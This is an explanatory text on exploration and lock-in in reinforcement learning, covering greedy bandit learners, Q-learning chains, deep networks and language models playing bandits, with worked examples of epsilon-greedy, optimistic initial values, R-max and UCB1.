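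### Very many arms

Greedy choice can also do well when there are very many arms, many of them nearly as good as the best. Banihashem and colleagues cite such results by Bayati and colleagues (2020) and by Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021). In one case, the arms' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and regret is sublinear if the number of arms is much larger than the square root of the number of rounds.

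The reason is closely related to how a learner gets stuck on B. The average of a mediocre arm can stay above a certain level forever, which can keep the learner from returning to a better arm. But the average of a very good arm can also stay above a high level, and with enough arms, at least one almost certainly will. As long as one arm's average stays above 0.9, a greedy learner cannot settle on an arm worth less than 0.9. It may wrongly drop hundreds of good arms, but it loses little because others are just as good.

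With rewards of 0 or 1, an arm whose value p is above 0.9 keeps its average above 0.9 at every pull with probability (p − 0.9)/0.1. If arm values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one arm in twenty does this. For a level of 0.99, it is one in two hundred. The chance that at least one arm stays above the level forever depends on the number of arms as follows.

| Number of arms | Some average always above 0.9 | Some average always above 0.99 |
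|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

With 1,000 arms, the learner almost always ends up losing no more than 0.01 per round. However, the warm-up, which pulls every arm once, loses about 500 in reward, so having this many arms helps only over a long period. The result is consistent with the failure theorems, because expected regret is still linear for a fixed number of arms. The loss per round shrinks as arms are added, but regret becomes sublinear only if the number of arms grows with the number of rounds.

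### Learners with prior beliefs, and users who explore for themselves

A greedy learner can also start with prior beliefs about the arms, update them correctly after each reward, and take the arm with the highest expected value. Suppose it initially expects a value of 0.6 from B and 0.5 from A, and the true values are drawn from its priors. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the probability that it never tries A is at least the difference between the two expectations, here 0.1.

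The proof tracks the expected advantage of B over A, which starts at 0.1. Because the learner updates correctly, the average of this value over all possible futures stays at 0.1. The learner tries A only when the value has fallen to zero or below, and the value can never exceed 1, so the learner must never try A in at least a tenth of runs. If the beliefs about the two arms are independent, B's rewards carry no information about A, so A is the better arm in some of those runs. Under mild conditions on the priors, expected regret is linear.

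Like the customers who each make one decision, this learner has no reason to gather information. Real customers often make several decisions in a row, and someone who plans to try five prompts on an AI system has a reason to experiment with the first. Even if each person experiments only a little, a long sequence of people might together explore enough. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* tests this idea with two arms and users who each control m consecutive rounds. Each user sees all earlier results and plans the m rounds to maximise their own expected benefit. Each pull subtracts a small amount from that benefit, and users may skip rounds.

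Users can still fail even though they explore. For any fixed m, they have a positive probability of giving up on the better arm after a limited number of pulls, and expected regret grows linearly if the cost of a pull is small enough. This holds whether users care about the sum of their rewards, the best reward or the worst reward.

Suppose again that users expect 0.6 from B and 0.5 from A, with every value of A equally likely at the start, and that each user has five rounds. If A's first five pulls all return 0, its expected value drops to 1/7. Four successes in a row would raise that only to 5/11, or about 0.45, and leave the user one round to benefit. If B's expected value stays near 0.6, trying A can't increase the user's expected total over five rounds, so the user doesn't try it. The next user has the same information and the same number of rounds, and so makes the same choice. Exploration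 stops because each user has too few rounds to benefit from it, although a single user with thousands of rounds might try A again.

Earlier theorems did not settle whether failure occurred because each person decided only once. The new result shows that letting each person make a few decisions is not enough to prevent it. However, the result's lower bound on the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as m grows, and it is not known how the true chance changes with m. For more than two arms, the proof covers only cases where two arms look much better than the rest from the start.

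The costs and the option to skip also matter. Without them, a user who cares only about the best result and gets a 1 in the first round has nothing more to gain or lose. If such users break ties at random, they sometimes pull the neglected arm, and later users learn from the result. In that version of the model, the crowd finds the better arm.

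## Lock-in in Q-learning, deep networks and language-model agents

In a game or a maze, unlike in a bandit, an action also determines which choices come next, so a learner that abandons one action may lose access to others. Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s,a) for each action in each state, has this problem.

### How a low value spreads back through a chain

After taking action a in state s, a Q-learner receives a reward, arrives in a next state s′ and makes this update:

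new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + step size × (reward + γ × highest Q in s′ − old Q(s,a)).

This is the bandit update, except that the learner also adds to the reward its estimate of what it can still earn from s′ if it takes the action it rates highest there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose each episode starts in state 1, and the learner can move to state 2 and then to state 3, with no reward for either move. In state 3 it can pull arm A, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. It can also stop in any state for a guaranteed reward of 0.6 in state 1, 0.5 in state 2 or 0.4 in state 3. With γ = 1, the best plan is to go on to arm A, whose expected reward is 0.7. The learner is greedy, its step size is 0.5, and all its estimates start correct. In the first episode, arm A gives 0, which has a probability of 0.3.

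| Episode | What the learner does | Going on from state 1 (stopping pays 0.6) | Going on from state 2 (stopping pays 0.5) | Arm A in state 3 (stopping pays 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | pulls A, gets 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 2 | stops in state 3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 3 | stops in state 3 | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.35 |
| 4 | stops in state 2 | 0.5625 | 0.475 | 0.35 |
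| 5 onwards | stops in state 1 | 0.5625 | 0.475 | 0.35 |

After the first episode, A's estimate is below 0.4, so the learner will stop in state 3 from now on. The next time it moves from state 2 to state 3, the highest estimate in state 3 is 0.4 instead of 0.7, so the update lowers its estimate for going on from state 2. One episode later, its estimate for going on from state 1 falls in the same way. From episode 5 on, the learner stops immediately and never sees states 2 and 3 again.

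The learner loses 0.3 per episode while it stops in state 3, 0.2 when it stops in state 2 and 0.1 once it stops in state 1, so someone watching the rewards would think it was making progress.

The maximum in the update limits how far a low estimate can spread. A's estimate of 0.35 did not spread beyond state 3, because the update passed back 0.4, the value of the next-best action. If state 3 had contained a second arm that the learner rated at 0.7, no underestimate would have spread.

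Recovery, however, is harder than in a bandit, where a learner with a constant step size usually returns to A eventually. In the chain, the learner no longer reaches state 3, so nothing that happens there can help it recover. Even resetting A's estimate to 0.7 by hand would not change the learner's behaviour, because it would still value going on from state 1 at 0.5625.

A Q-learner can also get stuck without bad luck. As *Exploration and Exploitation* points out, rewards may be delayed, so the first estimates of an action may not be a random sample of its value. If all estimates in the chain start at zero, the first trip from state 1 to state 2 leaves the estimate for continuing to state 2 at zero, however good arm A is. A greedy learner that then tries stopping in state 1 and receives 0.6 will stop there forever.

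### What a shared network changes

A table of estimates is impractical when the states are, for example, video game screens. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that computes the estimates from the state.

The usual ways of initialising a network produce value estimates near zero. If no reward is negative, zero is the lowest value an action could have, so *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) calls this a pessimistic initialisation. These starting values alone can lock a greedy learner into the worse action. The paper's example has one state and two actions, with fixed rewards of 0.1 and 1. The learner picks its first action at random, that action's estimate rises above zero, and the learner then repeats it forever, so half the time it only ever receives 0.1.

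Designers often encourage exploration by adding a reward bonus for rarely tried actions. In this example the bonus makes lock-in worse, because the learner receives it only for the action it takes, which raises that action's estimate further.

High starting values would solve the problem in a table, but a network does not preserve them. Its estimates all depend on the same weights, so an update for one action also changes the estimates for others. Rashid and colleagues set ten networks to start with high outputs and trained them on a few data points. Away from those points, the trained networks gave very different values.

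This can repair an abandoned estimate. A learner that has given up on an action in one state may still take it in similar-looking states, and good results there can raise the estimate in the first state too. But it can also lower a good estimate. Suppose each arm's estimate is the sum of a shared weight and a weight of its own, and every update moves both by the same amount. When the learner pulls B, A's estimate then moves half as far as B's. Suppose A's estimate starts at 0.65 and B's at 0.9, and B always gives a reward of 0.5. If the estimates were stored separately in a table, B's would fall below 0.65 and the learner would switch to A. With the shared weight, correcting the overestimate of B also lowers A's estimate, which falls towards 0.45 as B's falls towards 0.5. The learner therefore underestimates A and stays with B.

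Rashid and colleagues addressed this without changing the network itself, by adding C/(N + 1)^M to its estimates, where N counts how often the learner has taken that action in that state and C and M are constants. They used the raised values both to choose actions and in the maximum of the update. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, their method found the goal, while a DQN with only a bonus added to its rewards did not. A version that used the raised values only to choose actions also succeeded, so the important step was making untried actions look attractive when the learner chose. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the full method reliably explored 12 rooms, significantly more than the comparison methods, though over only four runs. These tasks do not test lock-in alone, because a learner that never reaches the goal has not found a good action to abandon.

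### Overestimation, and a cure that underestimates

The maximum in the Q-learning update also creates a bias in the opposite direction, toward values that are too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The higher estimate is 0.6 in three cases out of four and 0.4 in the other, for an average of 0.55. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages almost 0.6. Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum tends to pick one that is too high, and the update passes the error back to earlier states. Thrun and Schwartz described this problem in 1993. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) reduces it by using one set of estimates to pick the next action and another to value it.

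A greedy learner eventually corrects an overestimate of an action it takes, but in deep networks the errors can grow large first. Many methods therefore lower the estimates. In continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints, one network, the critic, estimates action values, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. Two widely used methods, SAC and TD3, train two critics and use the lower estimate.

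With the same errors of 0.1, the lower of two critics' estimates for one action averages 0.45. The learner then takes the maximum of these lower estimates, and whether the result is too low depends on how many actions it compares. The average is about 0.49 over two actions, a slight underestimate, but 0.59 over ten. The amount of pessimism therefore needs tuning, as *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) argues. The paper also shows that when critics already underestimate, using the lower bound gives a larger error than using their mean.

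The lower of two estimates equals their average minus half the difference between them, which is the same form as the pessimistic bandit learners' rating. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) found a similar danger in SAC and TD3, which they named "pessimistic underexploration." If the lower bound has a false peak, the actor concentrates its actions around it and rarely tries the more distant actions that would expose the error. They plotted the critic at six randomly sampled states from training a simulated four-legged robot and found this pattern in one. Learning can become very slow, but this isn't strictly lock-in, because the actor still adds some randomness to its actions.

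The method, OAC, explores towards an upper bound, the average of the critics' estimates plus a multiple of half their difference, but still trains on a lower bound. On the hardest task, controlling a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,033 ± 147 against 4,586 ± 117 for SAC, a modest gain of about 10%. Exploring with the lower bound instead reduced performance on this task, so optimism helped there, but it made little or no difference on the others.

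The best-tuned lower bound for training the actor was the mean of the two critics minus 3.65 times half their difference. This is far more pessimistic than taking the lower critic, which corresponds to a factor of 1. The best upper bound for exploration added 4.66 times half the difference. Pessimism apparently helped training and did harm only when used to choose what data to collect, although the tuning used a single run per setting.

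Later methods kept optimism in how they collect data. *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics* (2021) reports that adding a second actor to TD3, purely for exploration, reduced the problem on a toy task over 40 runs. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) analyses an optimistic critic. With high probability, this critic's estimates are never lower than the next step's estimates imply under any policy. Policy-gradient training can also make an agent's choices less varied, but by a different mechanism.

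### Language models playing bandits

A language model can play a bandit without being trained on it. The experimenter describes the arms in the prompt, adds the results so far and asks for the next choice. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn only from the prompt. It has no table of estimates for the experimenter to inspect, so these experiments are better evidence that models get stuck than of why they do.

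In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main problem, the best of five arms paid 1 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Runs of 100 rounds are too short and noisy for total reward to separate good learners from bad ones, so they counted suffix failures, which are runs where the learner never chooses the best arm after a given round (here, the halfway point). They compared the models with a greedy learner and two standard methods that explore, upper confidence bounds (UCB) and Thompson sampling.

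| Learner | Suffix failures | Rounds on the arm with the highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Greedy | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, with each arm's average in the prompt | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, with a hint to explore | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-4, with averages, a hint and repeated requests to reason step by step | 0% | 69% |

Each GPT-4 row comes from only ten runs, so the differences between 50%, 60% and 70% mean little. The basic prompt also failed in more than 60% of 20 longer runs of 500 rounds, which makes it less likely that the model was merely slow. Only the last prompt succeeded. With two others, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures but spread its choices almost evenly over the arms and never settled on the good ones.

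With the basic prompt, GPT-4 got stuck about as often as the greedy learner, but it chose the arm with the highest average so far in only about half the rounds, so a low estimate of the best arm can't be the whole explanation. When the prompt included the averages, GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like a greedy learner. When it failed with that prompt, the best arm probably had a low average or no results. Those failures are the closest in these data to greedy lock-in as defined for bandits. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 prepared histories and asked for single choices, but the results depended so much on the history that the cause of the failures remained unclear.

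*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports other ways that language models get stuck, based on tests of three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones tried 65%, and the models stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds. Unlucky results can't explain why a model neglects arms it has never tried. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, regardless of the reward. After many repetitions it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. This behavior looks like lock-in, but it can occur without the model underestimating the value of a good action.

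They also asked the largest model to calculate each arm's UCB rating and act on it. The model identified the right arm 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it took the best-rated arm among those it had already tried. When they made the model try every arm once at the start, it came close to UCB's performance, which suggests that untried arms were the main problem in these short runs. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also helped, raising the smallest model's coverage by 12 percentage points.

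But training for reward doesn't guarantee exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025), which trained language models on bandits, warns that a policy can earn a higher average reward yet occasionally fail catastrophically. It therefore also reports suffix failures, as does *DORA Explorer* (2026).

More capable models also commit early. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Each model played 30 runs of 50 rounds and saw each agent's record so far. In most runs it chose the same agent nearly every time, often the worse one. But 50 rounds are very few for this problem. Even after 25 questions to each agent, the better one would have the higher success rate only about 72% of the time. Committing this early is clearly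 poor exploration, but the experiment can't show that the models would never switch.

Evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and attributed 38 partly to limited exploration, such as settling on a poor strategy without testing alternatives. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explored three environments with no task to complete. Claude Opus 4.5 found about 90% of the predefined checkpoints on average, while GPT-4.1 found about half. But these agents gave up no reward by exploring, so the test leaves out the trade-off that causes lock-in.

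The clearest evidence on causes comes from *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), which tested three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25 and changed only their labels. The table gives regret on a scale from 0 (always taking the best arm) to 1 (always taking the worst). UCB scores 0.15.

| Model | Random labels | Best arm labelled "Highest" | Worst arm labelled "Highest" |
|---|---|---|---|
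| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

When the task was recommending clothes, OLMo's regret with the misleading labels reached 1.00, so it took the worst arm essentially every time. Unlucky results can't explain this, since trying each arm once would have revealed the best one. The models may have underestimated the arm labelled "Lowest" without trying it, but Austin and colleagues measured only the models' choices, not their expectations.

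They also found that the models explored much more when the rewards were −25, −50 and −75, even though the differences between the arms were the same. They attribute this to models comparing rewards with a scale they expect from their training text. A greedy learner whose estimates start at zero would behave similarly, because a positive reward makes the first arm look better than the untried ones and a negative reward makes it look worse.

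## Epsilon-greedy choice and optimistic initial values

The simplest protection against lock-in is to make the learner sometimes pick an arm at random. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the arm with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks among all the arms with equal chances. The random pick may be the top-rated arm, so with two arms and ε = 0.1 the learner takes the lower-rated arm in 5% of rounds.

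### Recovery from the locked state

Suppose A has returned 0 in the warm-up and B has returned 1. A greedy learner would never pull A again, but an epsilon-greedy learner pulls it about once in 20 rounds, however low A's estimate is. Each of those pulls has a 70% chance of returning 1, so A's expected average climbs from 0 to 0.35 after one more pull, 0.53 after three and 0.64 after ten.

B's average meanwhile settles near 0.5. A's average overtakes it once A has produced more ones than zeros, counting the zero from the warm-up. This requires a net gain of two, and each pull of A gains 0.4 on average, so it takes about five more pulls, or 100 rounds. The learner loses about 19 in reward during those rounds. Afterwards, apart from occasional relapses, A has the higher estimate and the learner loses reward only through random pulls of B, at an average of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per round.

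A smaller ε reduces this lasting cost but delays the recovery in proportion.

| ε | Rounds between pulls of A while B leads | Average rounds until A overtakes B | Lasting loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

With any constant ε, regret is still linear. At ε = 0.1 it reaches about 10,000 after a million rounds, so by the first-order test this learner fails just as a greedy one does. Its random trials keep any run from staying stuck on B forever, but it loses 0.01 per round in every run. The greedy learner loses 0.2 per round in the runs where it settles on B and nothing in the long run otherwise, so it would lose less on average if enough warm-up data brought the chance of settling on B below 5%.

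A standard textbook test shows the same pattern with more arms, using 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten arms each. The arms' values are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rewards vary around those values with the same standard deviation. Over 1,000 rounds, a greedy learner levelled off at a reward of about 1 per round, compared with a best possible of about 1.55. It found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. Learners with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 both did better in the end. The one with ε = 0.1 usually found the best arm sooner, but it could never take that arm more than 91% of the time, because nine in ten of its random picks were of other arms. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 99.1%, but the learner approaches it more slowly.

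### Lowering epsilon over time

The obvious improvement is to explore a lot at first and less later. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* gives a schedule with a proof. In round n, the learner uses

ε = c × K / (d² × n), or 1 if that is smaller,

where K is the number of arms, c is a constant and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the second best. For A and B, d can be 0.2. With c = 6, ε is then 300/n, so the learner picks at random for the first 300 rounds, in 10% of cases by round 3,000 and in 0.1% by round 300,000.

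The regret from random picks grows logarithmically because the sum of 1/n does. In a million rounds, the learner makes about 2,730 random picks. Half of them land on B, for a regret of about 270, compared with 10,000 at a constant ε of 0.1. The next nine million rounds add about 70 to the regret, compared with 90,000 at the constant ε.

The proof also has to show that the learner's greedy picks are seldom wrong. By round n, each arm has had roughly (c/d²) × ln n random pulls. The chance that an average of s rewards is too high by half the gap or more is at most e^(−s × gap²/2), and the same bound holds for averages that are too low. Substituting the number of random pulls for s turns this bound into a power of 1/n. If c is large enough (above 5, according to the paper), the chance of ranking the arms wrongly falls faster than 1/n, so the expected number of such mistakes stays bounded however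 long the learner plays.

If ε shrinks too fast, lock-in becomes possible again. For example, when ε is 1/n² in round n, from the third round on, the learner makes only finitely many random picks, because the sum of 1/n² is finite. After the unlucky warm-up, it has an 82% chance of never trying A again.

A schedule can also prevent lock-in in the strict sense but make exploration too rare to help in practice. With ε = 1/n, the learner is certain to keep trying A forever. But if it still prefers B in round 1,000, it will make on average only five more random pulls of A by about round 22 million.

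Choosing the right schedule therefore requires knowing roughly how large the gap is, and the learner usually doesn't know this. The paper tested the method on seven problems with two or ten arms, for 100,000 rounds each. It set d to the true gap and searched for the best c separately for each problem. With this tuning, epsilon-greedy choice almost always did best of the methods tested. But no single c worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and results usually got worse quickly as c moved away from its best value. If c was too small, regret grew linearly throughout the experiment.

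The method did less well with ten arms whose values ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, because its random picks went to the worst arms as often as to the nearly best ones. *Exploration and Exploitation* describes an alternative called softmax, which picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(estimate/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. This gives more trials to arms that look promising, but the estimates it relies on may be wrong. With τ = 0.1, A's estimate at 0 and B's at 0.5, the learner tries A only about once in 150 rounds. Once both estimates are correct, it pulls B, the worse arm, in 12% of rounds. In this example, softmax therefore explores less while A's estimate is wrong than after it has been corrected. Epsilon-greedy choice has an advantage when the learner wrongly rates an arm as poor, because it ignores the estimates when it explores.

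### When the good outcome is many steps away

Random trials work much less well if the learner must take several unusual actions in a row to reach the good outcome. In the three-state chain, one unlucky pull of arm A eventually led the Q-learner to stop in state 1 for 0.6, although going on to A was worth 0.7. To pull A again, it must randomly pick the lower-valued action three times in a row. With ε = 0.1 and two actions in each state, each pick has a probability of 0.05, so this happens in about one in 8,000 episodes (0.05³).

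Shorter detours are more common, but they don't help. About once in 20 episodes, the learner goes on to state 2 by chance, where it usually follows its estimates again, stops and gets 0.5. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimate in state 2, which is also 0.5, so the estimate for going on from state 1 falls from 0.5625 towards 0.5. The learner gets an accurate value for going on and then behaving as it currently does, not for going on and then pulling A.

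Even a successful pull of A corrects only the estimate in state 3. The learner must go from state 1 to state 3 again before the improvement can reach state 2. That trip takes two random choices and happens about once in 400 episodes.

*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) gives the general formula (ε/K)^k for the probability of a particular sequence of k exploratory actions when there are K actions to choose from. For ten steps, two actions and ε = 0.1, this is about one in ten trillion. Convergence proofs can rely on epsilon-greedy choice because every sequence remains possible, but the learner rarely gets more than a few steps from its usual path.

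Their remedy is to repeat a random action instead of choosing a new one at every step. With probability ε, the learner picks a random action and a random number of steps to repeat it. The probability of n steps is proportional to 1/n², so most repeats are short, but about 6% last ten steps or more. The probability of starting a run of at least ten steps in one particular direction is then about one in 300. In the three-state chain, if going on and pulling A were the same action, the learner would reach A by chance roughly once in 80 episodes instead of once in 8,000.

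Dabney and colleagues chose this distribution because it allows very long runs without making them the norm. The learner can't reach distant rewards if long runs are too rare, but it spends nearly all its time exploring if they are too common. In four small tasks with rare rewards, including a grid with a single reward on the far side, the method clearly beat ordinary epsilon-greedy choice.

They also tested it on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a strong existing agent. The median score rose from 16.4 to 17.8, on a scale where human play scores 1, and the average shortfall relative to humans fell from 0.102 to 0.077. Replacing it with a reward bonus for novelty often gave better results on the games where exploration is hardest, but lowered the median to 11.1.

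Repeating an action helps only if the action keeps having a similar effect. Dabney and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can waste thousands of steps walking into a wall, and that the method should do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy choice in a maze that turns every few steps. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that drawing the number of repeats from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those with a lot of physical contact. The paper's own method, which sets the number of repeats by how new the current state is, did better. Random trials, whether single or repeated, are unsafe where some actions are disastrous.

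### Optimistic initial values

A learner can also explore without randomness if its initial estimates are too high. Suppose rewards are at most 1 and every estimate starts at 2. Whichever arm the greedy learner pulls returns less than estimated, so that arm's estimate falls and another arm looks better. This method uses the asymmetry between low and high estimates, because a greedy learner tests its overestimates by acting on them.

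How long the optimism lasts depends on the step size. With plain averages, the step size at the first pull is 1, so the new estimate is 2 + 1 × (reward − 2), which is just the reward. The starting value therefore only makes the learner pull each arm once, as the one-pull warm-up does, and the 15% chance of A returning 0 and B returning 1 remains.

With a constant step size of 0.1, the first zero lowers an estimate only from 2 to 1.8. After n zeros in a row the estimate is 2 × 0.9^n, so A's falls below 0.5 only after 14 zeros. The chance of A starting with 14 zeros is about one in 21 million. In a typical run, the learner switches back and forth while both estimates fall. A's estimate levels off near 0.7, and B's takes about 19 pulls to fall that far, so this first phase adds only about 4 to the regret.

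The result was similar in the ten-armed test, where the optimistic learner was greedy, with a constant step size of 0.1 and estimates starting at 5, far above almost any reward. The other learner was epsilon-greedy, with ε = 0.1, the same step size and estimates starting at 0. The optimistic learner did worse at first because it kept switching arms, but better later, when it had mostly stopped exploring and the epsilon-greedy learner was still making some random picks.

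However, this optimism works only once. When the estimates have fallen to realistic levels, the learner is an ordinary greedy learner, and later bad luck can mislead it. With a constant step size, four zeros in a row lower A's estimate from 0.7 to 0.46. Such a run is certain to happen eventually, typically within a few hundred pulls. The learner then takes B forever if B always pays exactly 0.5, and it can stay with B for a very long time if B's rewards are random. *Exploration and Exploitation* gives the same warning for noisy environments and advises combining optimism with another method of exploration.

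An optimistic starting value can also have a lasting effect on averages if the designer counts it as, say, ten imaginary rewards of 2. A's estimate then falls below 0.5 only if its zeros ever outnumber its ones by more than 30. The chance of that is (3/7)^31, or about four in a trillion, and the extra pulls of B add about 13 to the regret. Because averages change less as rewards accumulate, this protects the learner much better than a constant step size does. But the protection is weaker when the actions are closer in value. If A's value were 0.52 instead of 0.7, the chance of its estimate ever falling below 0.5 would be about 8%. As with the schedules for ε, the designer has to choose the amount of exploration without knowing how much the problem needs.

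Optimistic initial values also work poorly when payoffs change, because the method's drive to explore is inherently temporary, according to the notes *2.5 Optimistic Initial Values*. If B's value rose to 0.9 after the learner had settled on A, an epsilon-greedy learner would start getting evidence of the change within about 20 rounds, but an optimistic learner might never detect it.

### Optimism in problems with many states

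Optimism has a larger advantage over random trials when the good outcome is several steps away, because the learner can plan a route to an action it has not tested. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) builds on this idea. The learner keeps a model of where each action leads and what reward it gives. Until the learner has tried an action in a state often enough, that action in the model gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives the same reward forever. The learner computes the best T-step plan in this model and follows it.

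In the three-state chain, the model would predict the maximum reward for arm A until the learner had tried A enough times. The best plan from state 1 would therefore be to go on twice and pull A. The learner would follow this plan in every episode, whereas an epsilon-greedy learner stuck in state 1 needs three lucky picks to pull A.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such a learner always either earns close to the best possible reward or has a good chance of reaching an action it has not tested enough. The model overrates untested actions, so the plan's value in the model is at least as high as the best achievable value in reality. If the plan rarely leads to an untested action, the model is accurate almost everywhere the learner goes, and the learner earns about the plan's value in the model. Otherwise, the learner collects new data, and because the number of actions to test is finite,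 this exploration eventually ends. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average reward gets close to the best achievable within a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions, the planning horizon T, 1/δ and the reciprocal of the permitted shortfall.

A polynomial number of trials can still be very large. With three states, T = 3, rewards up to 1 and an accuracy setting of 0.1, the proof's formula for how many trials are enough gives about 47 million for each action. A practical version would have to use far fewer and give up the guarantee.

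Q-learning can use optimism without a model. Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, calculate how high the starting values must be for a greedy Q-learner to end up with a nearly optimal policy. Each update multiplies the weight of the starting value by (1 − step size). If the optimism is to last for M updates, the starting value must be at least

highest possible value / [(1 − step size 1) × (1 − step size 2) × … × (1 − step size M)].

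In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant step size of 0.1, an action that keeps returning 0 needs a starting value of about 2.9 for its estimate to stay above 1 through ten updates, and about 194 for fifty. A starting value of 2 keeps the estimate above 1 for only six pulls. With plain averages, the first reward completely replaces the starting value, so no finite starting value is high enough.

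During those M updates, unlucky rewards can't bring an action's estimate below its true value. Even-Dar and Mansour choose M large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, later estimates never fall more than slightly below the true value. When this holds, a greedy learner can't wrongly abandon a clearly better action. Their proof needs step sizes that shrink over time so that the estimates settle, so it doesn't cover the constant step size of 0.1. A failure probability of up to δ also remains, because the optimism is added only once, at the start. Even-Dar and Mansour also describe a variant that keeps raising an action's rating while the learner isn't taking it, which converges to the optimal policy itself.

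High starting values can take a long time to wear off when there are many states. According to *Exploration and Exploitation*, a state starts to look bad only when all its actions do, and an action keeps looking good as long as it leads to other states that look good. In the chain, an overestimate in state 3 would keep both earlier states looking good, just as the underestimate there made them look bad.

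The guarantees also require that the learner can return to the states it needs to learn about. Even-Dar and Mansour assume that every state can be reached from every other, and Brafman and Tennenholtz regard their own result as mainly interesting in that case. In their example, a learner starts in a state with one good action, and any other action leads to a much worse state. Without prior knowledge, the learner can't know which action is good until it has tried the others, and if there is no way back, it can't recover from its first wrong try. This problem doesn't arise in the three-state chain, because every episode starts in state 1.

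## Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Optimistic initial values protect a learner only until the optimism wears off. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods keep renewing it by rating each arm at its average reward so far plus a bonus that grows while the arm goes untried. Thompson sampling has a similar effect, but relies on random draws from the learner's beliefs about each arm. Neither method requires knowing the gap between the arms' expected rewards, whereas a good schedule for ε does.

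### The UCB1 index

The best-known method of this kind is UCB1, from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The learner first pulls every arm once. From then on it pulls the arm with the highest index:

index = average + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm.

While the learner neglects an arm, the arm's n stays fixed but ln t keeps growing, so its bonus grows without limit, though slowly. For an arm with a single pull, the bonus is 2.1 after 10 rounds, 3.0 after 100 and 5.3 after a million. The favoured arm's bonus shrinks towards zero, and after 999 pulls in 1,000 rounds it is only 0.12. No average can exceed 1, so the neglected arm must eventually have the higher index, whatever the results so far, which rules out lock-in in every run.

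Suppose A returns 0 in the warm-up and B returns 1, which would lock a greedy learner into B. UCB1 also picks B for the next two pulls. If one of those pulls returns 1 and the other returns 0, the results after four pulls are as follows:

| Arm | Pulls | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| B | 3 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.63 |

The learner therefore tries A again on the fifth pull. Even if B had returned 1 every time, the learner would have gone back to A on the seventh.

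UCB1 takes longer to go back to A after a longer run of bad luck. If all ten pulls of A have given a reward of 0 and B's average stays at 0.5, UCB1 goes back to A around round 60, when B has had about 50 pulls.

### The regret of UCB1 and the Lai–Robbins bound

The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality. The chance that an average of n rewards is too low by at least the bonus is at most e^(−2 × n × bonus²), which works out to 1/t⁴. The same limit holds for averages that are too high. After the first pull of each arm, UCB1 can pull B only if at least one of these is true:

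- A's average is too low by at least A's bonus;
- B's average is too high by at least B's bonus;
- B's bonus is more than half the gap.

The third condition can't hold once B has had 8 ln T / gap² pulls. The first two are so rare that, together with rounding, they add at most 4.3 pulls of B on average, however long the learner plays. Multiplying by the gap gives the guarantee for each inferior arm:

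regret ≤ 8 ln T / gap + 4.3 × gap.

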